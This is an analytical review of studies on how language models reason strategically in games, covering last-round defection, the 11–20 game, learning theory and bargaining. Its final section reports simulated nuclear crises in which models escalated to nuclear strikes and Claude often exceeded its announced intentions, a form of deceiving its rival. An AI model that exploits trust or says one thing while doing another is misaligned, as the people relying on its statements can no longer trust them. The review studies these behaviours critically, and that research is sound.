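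which holds for any δ above 0.5. At 80%, full contribution can therefore be an equilibrium, while with a known last round it can't be. The smaller models contributed the same in both versions.

But when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept giving its usual amount at all temperatures but one. Teo infers that it had learned to associate uncertain endings with cooperation and did not reason backward from the end. This is plausible, but the test has two weaknesses. First, a player who contributes out of generosity, or because the others do, has no reason to stop in the last round, even if she understands it perfectly. Second, the prompt that Teo prints describes a ten-round game but announces the final round after a history of only two. If the models received this version, they had some reason to doubt that the game was about to end.

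Affonso also announced the number of rounds in the cooperation games, and some models reacted strongly to the last round. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, averaged over games and opponents.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 62% | 65% | 56% |
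| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 66% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 50% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 32% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 13% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 3 models almost completely stopped cooperating in round 10. Affonso sees this as reputation-building, in which a player cooperates to gain the other's trust and then exploits it once the other can no longer retaliate. According to Affonso, the Gemini models have learned the logic of games with a known end.

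The three models applied at most the first step of that logic. A player who expects the other to defect in round 10 should defect in round 9, but none of them cooperated much less in round 9 than in round 8. Stopping there may have been right, because they played only against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, none of which took the round number into account. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round 10 earns 32 points, while defecting from round 9 earns 30. The games therefore don't test whether the models would have gone a second step against an opponent who also anticipated the end. The models may also have recalled the familiar advice to defect in the last round rather than worked it out.

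GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as full backward induction requires. But it hardly ever cooperated even with opponents who had just cooperated, though cooperating for a few more rounds would often have earned it more. Affonso prints a sample answer that describes defection as the dominant strategy, which is true of a single round, so the model probably treated each round as a separate game.

### Whether scale explains the difference

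Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than 32 billion parameters, which would reconcile the two studies. But not all of Affonso's models collapsed to defection in the last round, though Teo describes them that way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both much stronger than GPT-4.1, cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9. Affonso cites research showing that people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

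Affonso favors the explanation that cooperation has become a goal in itself for these Claude models, though they may simply not have applied backward induction. Fairness comes up 4.7 times per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning, compared with 1.4 times in Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.2 times in GPT-5 Nano's. Equilibrium comes up three times as often in GPT-5 Nano's reasoning as in Claude's. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about defection in round 10.

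We can't tell from word counts whether Claude worked out that defecting would give it a higher payoff in round 10 and decided against it. We would have to read its last-round explanations for signs that it had compared the payoffs. The sample answers can also be misleading. In the one Affonso prints for Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperates after a defection, which it did less than 5% of the time.

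Cooperation has also moved in opposite directions as companies released newer models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for version 2.0 to 57% for version 3. If stronger reasoning pushed models toward defection, cooperation should have fallen at both companies. Training that shapes how a model treats others seems a more likely cause, though Affonso's comparison can't establish it.

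Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because the models faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 40% of its choices and Opus 4.6 in 72%, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation increases with capability. But Haiku's opponents, mostly other language models, had defected in half of the preceding rounds, while Opus's opponents had defected in 28%. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus and responded to each as before, it would have cooperated about half the time, so the difference in opponents may explain more than a third of the gap.

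Longer thinking made little difference to average cooperation. Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of its choices without thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without and 26.5% with. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%). Averages over ten rounds could hide a change in the last one, but R1's cooperation stayed roughly flat to the end, so extensive reasoning training does not always produce a last-round effect.

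The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to scale. Teo's prompt asked only for a number, while Affonso's models usually wrote out reasons before they chose. Teo's players could lower their contributions gradually and faced three other players, whereas most evidence on last-round defection comes from games with a simple choice between cooperating and defecting. A fair test of scale would give models of all sizes the same game and opportunity to reason, and vary only whether the prompt reveals the last round. It would also need opponents that anticipate the end, since a model has no reason to defect before round 10 against a program that doesn't anticipate it.

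## Whether equally capable agents still reason about each other in a bounded way

Suppose both players in an 11–20 game reason exactly k steps, with k anywhere from 1 to 9. Each believes that the other stops one step earlier and will request 21 − k. Each therefore requests 20 − k and expects to receive 40 − k, including the bonus of 20. But because their requests match, neither gets the bonus and both receive 20 − k. Two level-3 players, for example, both request 17, expect 37 and receive 17. If they had not thought about each other, both would have requested and received 20.

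If both players take one more step, they make the same mistake one shekel lower. At level 10, each player expects the other to request 11, so she requests 20, which returns the chain to its start. She receives the 20 she expected, but she is still wrong about the other player, who also requested 20. She could have received 39 by requesting 19. An extra step earns a player more only if the other player doesn't take it too. A level-4 player who meets a level-3 player receives 36, but a level-5 player in her place would receive 15.

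This error is built into the level-k model, where every player believes that the others reason less deeply. Players who know that they are equally deep have to give up that belief. No single request then works for all of them, because if they all chose the same number, each would do better by changing their own.

Players can remove the error only by randomising. A request of x earns x plus 20 times the probability that the other player requests x + 1. For each request from 15 to 19 to earn the same on average as the guaranteed 20 from requesting 20, the other player must request x + 1 with probability (20 − x)/20. This gives the equilibrium probabilities for requests from 20 down to 16, which add up to 75%. The remaining 25% goes to 15.

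| Request | Probability of this request | Probability that the other requests one more | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | none | 20 |
| 19 | 10% | 5% | 19 + 1 = 20 |
| 18 | 15% | 10% | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| 17 | 20% | 15% | 17 + 3 = 20 |
| 16 | 25% | 20% | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| 14 | 0% | 25% | 14 + 5 = 19 |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 13 |

In this equilibrium, both players have correct beliefs about how likely each request is, but each can still predict the other's actual request at most a quarter of the time. Each player wins the bonus in only about 16% of games. A low rate of correct forecasts between two strong players therefore doesn't always indicate shallow reasoning.

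Arad and Rubinstein's students played far from the equilibrium mixture. Of the 108 who played the basic version, 32% requested 17, 30% requested 18, 12% requested 19 and 6% requested 20. Against them, a request of 17 earned 23 shekels on average, while the equilibrium mixture would have earned 20.3. A player who knows how many steps equally capable opponents reason can therefore earn more than one who plays the equilibrium, as long as the opponents don't know this too. If all the students had learned these figures and moved to 17, the best request would have been 16. Only six students mentioned in their explanations that the best replies form a cycle.

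### Finding the answer without taking the steps

In the beauty contest, equally capable players can find the equilibrium without working through each step of reasoning, because a number x is a best reply to itself only if x = (2/3)x, which means x = 0. Even a small model may have done this when its opponents were described as "yourself". In the 11–20 game, the matching equation is x = x − 1, which has no solution. Two equally capable players therefore have to do more than recognize that they are alike. They have to work out a probability for each number and then choose at random using those probabilities.

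Copies of one model might try a different shortcut. A player who is certain that her copy will make the same choice as her knows she can't get the bonus, so she requests 20. A player who treats the copy's choice as already settled would object that requesting 19 earns 39 against a copy that requests 20. Decision theorists disagree about who is right. Evidential decision theory treats a player's choice as evidence about her copy's choice, while causal decision theory considers only what her choice can cause.

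Copies that share the same probabilities but draw separately can earn more than both the certain 20 and the equilibrium payoff. When each requests 19 with probability 47.5% and 20 otherwise, each earns 24.5 on average. The same objection applies, because a player who always requested 19 against this mixture would earn 29.5 on average. Even when similarity makes a copy easy to predict, a player still has to decide how to respond.

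### Why the limits might fade

In Alaoui and Penta's model, people stop after a few steps partly because each step takes effort. A language model can write out ten steps with almost no effort, and most of the models that Zhang and Sarkar tested did so with few mistakes. If effort limits the depth of reasoning, agents should reason more deeply when each step takes less effort.

In the 11–20 game, however, extra steps of reasoning only take a player through the same cycle of choices again. The better argument for capable agents is that they can compute an equilibrium directly. The calculation above involves no levels of reasoning and needs only school arithmetic. Two equally strong programs with random number generators could both play this mixture, and neither could then gain by reasoning further.

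Predicting by similarity also becomes more useful when many agents run on the same few models. A model can predict what its copy will do by working out what it would do in the copy's position. It then uses the same reasoning process that it is trying to predict, including any mistakes in that process.

Even with these advantages, a player who can solve a game still has to judge whether an equally capable opponent will use the solution, so her beliefs may limit how deeply she reasons. In the 11–20 game, playing the equilibrium is safe against an opponent who also plays it, but against Arad and Rubinstein's students it would have earned 2.7 shekels less per game than always requesting 17.

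Many games also have more than one equilibrium. Mu and colleagues' coordination game pays both agents 5 points if they make different choices. In equilibrium, either agent can take A while the other takes B, or both can choose by tossing a coin. Two identical agents with no way to tell their roles apart can't arrange who takes A, however much they compute. In a single round, the best they can do is toss a coin, which earns each of them 2.5 points on average.

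### Why they might remain

One reason limits can persist is that two agents can't both fully simulate each other. Suppose agent A predicts agent B by running through all of B's reasoning, then does some further computation, c, to choose a reply. A's total computation is then at least B's plus c. If B predicts A in the same way, B's total is at least A's plus c. These can't both be true, since each agent would have to do more computation than the other. At least one of them must stop early or find a shortcut, even if both have twice as much computing power.

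This argument rules out two agents each fully simulating the other, but it doesn't rule out accurate prediction. An agent can often learn the result of a long calculation without repeating it, as the algebra for the beauty contest shows. This works only when the game or the opponent has a simple enough structure.

More capable agents also make the game harder. In a ten-round game with two actions, a player who can react to all of the other's past moves has to decide what to do after each of 1,023 possible histories, which gives her 2^1023 possible plans. Her opponent needs to consider only a handful of these if he knows that she can only repeat or copy moves, but he can rule out very few in advance if she can follow any plan. As two agents grow stronger together, each gains computing power but also becomes harder to predict, and the extra computing power may not be enough to make up for this.

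A player who could easily reason further may also stop because she is unsure what an equally capable opponent will do. Arad and Rubinstein calculate that requesting 18 is the best choice for a player who is more than 52.5% sure that the other will request 19. To request 17, she needs to be more than 55% sure that the other will request 18. If she thinks the other player will otherwise request 20, the threshold keeps rising by 2.5 percentage points per step. A request of 11 then makes sense only if she is more than 70% sure that the other will request 12, and few players could be that sure about an opponent as clever as themselves.

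### What two learners can know about each other

Two agents who meet repeatedly can learn from each other's moves instead of simulating each other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the classic positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. In their setting, players repeat a game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs and starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might use. After every round, she updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the strategies that made the observed moves likely. She always follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff.

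In a working-paper version for two players, Kalai and Lehrer require that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that she assigns positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Both players then eventually predict accurately how the game will continue and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They learn to do this from experience, without needing to reason through any fixed number of steps.

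Even a tiny grain of truth limits how often a player fails to predict her opponent's next move. Suppose a game has two actions, the opponent follows a fixed rule, and the player starts by giving that rule a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability that her beliefs assign to the whole series of moves she sees can then never fall below 1 in 1,000. It falls by at least half each time she thinks the opponent's actual next move is no more likely than the alternative, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

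It is much harder to ensure that players have a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. Each player chooses a best reply to their own beliefs, so those beliefs have to cover opponents who are equally sophisticated learners. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each player considers only rules of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", the best reply to any beliefs about these rules is another rule of the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, the best reply no longer belongs to the set, and neither player's beliefs include the other's strategy. According to the paper, this is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful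 than the environment it learns about, which can't be true of both players at once.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A person who considers every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to the exact true bias, yet her forecasts become accurate. Players can likewise learn to predict each other if their beliefs come close enough to the truth.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that prediction and best response can conflict in a large class of games. He assumed that each player can learn to predict a varied set of strategies that includes simple variations on its members. In matching pennies, for example, Row wins when the two players' choices match. Suppose Row's best strategy belongs to such a set. A similar set for Column then contains the rule "work out what Row's strategy does next and play the opposite",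 which is hardly more complicated than the strategy itself. Row loses every round against this rule. But by assumption she can learn to predict it, and she could then win by changing her moves. The strategy therefore can't be her best one, so her best strategy must lie outside the set. Greater ability doesn't solve this problem if it enlarges the set of strategies players use as much as the set they can predict.

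Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assumed instead that players are unsure of each other's payoffs, which vary slightly over a continuous range. A player then almost always strictly prefers one action, so she doesn't randomise. In a game like matching pennies, an opponent who could forecast her action would exploit it, and she would then switch. Foster and Young proved that in such games, rational players who see only each other's actions can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. However long they play, their forecasts remain badly wrong in some share of rounds.

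Leike and colleagues responded to this line of work by constructing a set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. The set includes every strategy a computer program can follow and the best replies of Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the whole set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device from earlier work that included *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with probability above p. The oracle must return yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability equals p. The other program may use the same oracle, so two programs can query it about each other.

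Such an oracle is possible because it can answer some questions at random. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither output is then more likely, so the random answer is allowed. Similarly, in matching pennies, Column can't profit from playing the opposite of Row's next move if a coin toss decides that move. The best strategies in the set generally rely on this randomness, and strategies that always pick a definite action typically lie outside the set.

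The result depends on strong assumptions. The game must have finitely many actions and observations, its rewards must be bounded, and players must discount future rewards in a computable way. All agents need access to the same reflective oracle, and no program can implement one exactly. A program can produce a series of approximations that converges to one, but nobody can tell when an approximation is good enough. The original proof covers yes-or-no outputs, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this part of the result to outputs with more than two possible values.

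Even with a grain of truth, agents that don't know the rules of the game can get stuck playing badly. In another example by Leike and colleagues, Row repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while Column always plays heads. Row wins two thirds of the rounds and Column one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy. Each knows what its current strategy earns, but starts out almost certain that any deviation will end all future rewards, so neither tries.

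Agents that experiment avoid this problem. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. If all agents do this, the probability that each plays almost a best response approaches 100%. But they may never learn what the others would do in situations that don't arise, such as when a threat is never tested.

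The positive result does not overturn Foster and Young's negative one. Beliefs can give positive probability to only as many strategies as could be numbered in a list, and payoffs from a continuous range create more kinds of opponent than that. Leike and colleagues showed that equal power alone doesn't make mutual prediction impossible. But their agents share an oracle that no one can build, and the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, so two negotiating programs with twenty rounds left may never come close to predicting each other.

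### Bargaining between models

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an office marketplace in which Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. In some versions of the market, some employees had agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Opus agents sold goods to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. This fits the idea that a reasoning advantage disappears when both sides have it.

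Better prediction of the opponent may not be the cause, however. The Opus agent opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while the Haiku agent opened at $40 and sold it for $35. Higher opening prices and competition between buyers could explain such gaps even if neither agent thought about what the other expected. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), reran book-trading markets dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did, but it also compares results and doesn't isolate depth of reasoning.

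Larger collections of negotiations have the same limitation, because a strong negotiator may predict the other side well or may simply open high and concede slowly. *PieArena* (2026) ranks models by how well they do against each other in negotiation cases from business schools. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces a comparison of five leading models, but names neither the models nor the winner.

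*LLM Rationalis?* is more relevant here because it compares how people and four language models made concessions. People adapted to the situation and inferred their opponent's position, while the models started from extreme offers and stuck to fixed targets, whatever their bargaining power. Two equally capable models that bargain this way are bounded in the simple sense that they make little use of information about each other. But a rigid offer can also be a tactic, and ruling this out would require asking each model what it thinks the other will accept.

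### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did ask models for such predictions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne assigned the options values from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

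The table shows how far the models' forecasts were from what their opponents did. A positive bias means that a model expected its opponents to be less aggressive than they were.

| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

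In the text, Payne attributes these errors to the games without deadlines, but the table is labelled as covering all games. The label must be right, because the forecasts add up to about 650, almost exactly two for each of the tournament's 329 turns.

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. Every conventional option, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war, has a value between 3 and 100. A forecast of "limited military probing" (50) on every turn would have been within 50 points whenever the opponent kept to conventional action. Neighbouring nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so a forecast that is off by just one option can count as a failure. Nuclear actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving up one to three options, which no opponent could have foreseen.

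Claude was the most accurate although it was the oldest of the three models, so the results don't suggest that newer models predict their rivals better. But the models faced different opponents and situations. GPT-5.2 made about 80 of its 280 forecasts in a long, quiet game against its own copy. Gemini played 10 of its 14 games under deadlines, compared with 6 of 14 for Claude, counting a game between two copies of a model as two games. Sudden escalation was more common in games with deadlines. A fairer ranking would compare forecasts of the same opponent in the same crisis.

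The largest errors reveal more than the averages. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against other models. With one, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. Its opponents often failed to see the change coming:

| Crisis and turn | Model making the forecast | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) |
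| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | Maximum conventional effort (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) |
| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

In the last two cases, accidents then turned GPT-5.2's choice into full strategic nuclear war.

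In the first three crises, GPT-5.2 was behind with almost no time left. Restraint would have guaranteed defeat, and its opponents knew both the score and the deadline. They could have asked what they would do in the same position, which takes a single step of strategic reasoning. Instead, their forecasts mostly extended GPT-5.2's past behaviour, an approach that worked until the incentives changed. Before the resource race ended, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns. Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats.

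The models did see some of the danger. Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and Gemini wrote that repeated false alarms might hide a real strike. Payne concludes that the models recognised the risk but failed to include it in their forecasts. This may be too harsh, since a forecast of the single most likely action omits less likely ones, even if they are serious. If Gemini put the chance of a nuclear strike at 30%, it could reasonably forecast a conventional attack, and its mistake was to leave itself unprotected. The models also stated how confident they were, so one could check whether they gave such outcomes too little weight.

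Models may also misjudge a rival by treating it as a copy of themselves. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at judging its own behaviour. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose. If he is right, a model that assumes its rival reasons as it does can misread one that is equally capable but trained differently. GPT-5.2's interpretation wasn't absurd, though, since deliberate deception and poor self-control can look the same from outside.

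In *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study, Payne (2026) adds that Claude's rivals were usually a step behind in noticing its strategy. Claude kept to its announcements in 84% of its low-level actions but exceeded them in 70% of its mid-level and 60% of its high-level ones. These figures group turns by Claude's actions, which its rivals learned only afterwards. Judging whether the rivals should have adapted sooner would require knowing how often Claude's mild announcements were followed by severe actions.

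The games between copies of the same model come closest to a test of equal players. The two Claudes reached the nuclear options on turn 4, and one of them won on turn 7. The two Geminis reached them on turn 1 and finished after 9 turns. The two GPT-5.2s played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne argues from the Claude game that players who find each other's threats believable may escalate faster, but the GPT-5.2s found each other just as believable and had the calmest game. The crises also differed, and only the Geminis had a deadline, so three games can't separate these influences from the effect of the model.

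The copies also did not always seem to anticipate what would happen. On turn 5, one Claude was almost four points ahead in a game that ends at five, and two turns later it had lost. One copy led a rising power and the other a declining one, so to predict its opponent, each had to imagine how it would act in the other role rather than just consider its own next move.

Payne's accuracy figures combine these games with all the others, but he has published the full results, so one could calculate the forecast errors for games between copies separately. The Claude game contains only about 14 forecasts and the Gemini game about 18. The GPT-5.2 game has about 80, but a low error there would mean little, because giving the same forecast every turn would probably have done well too.
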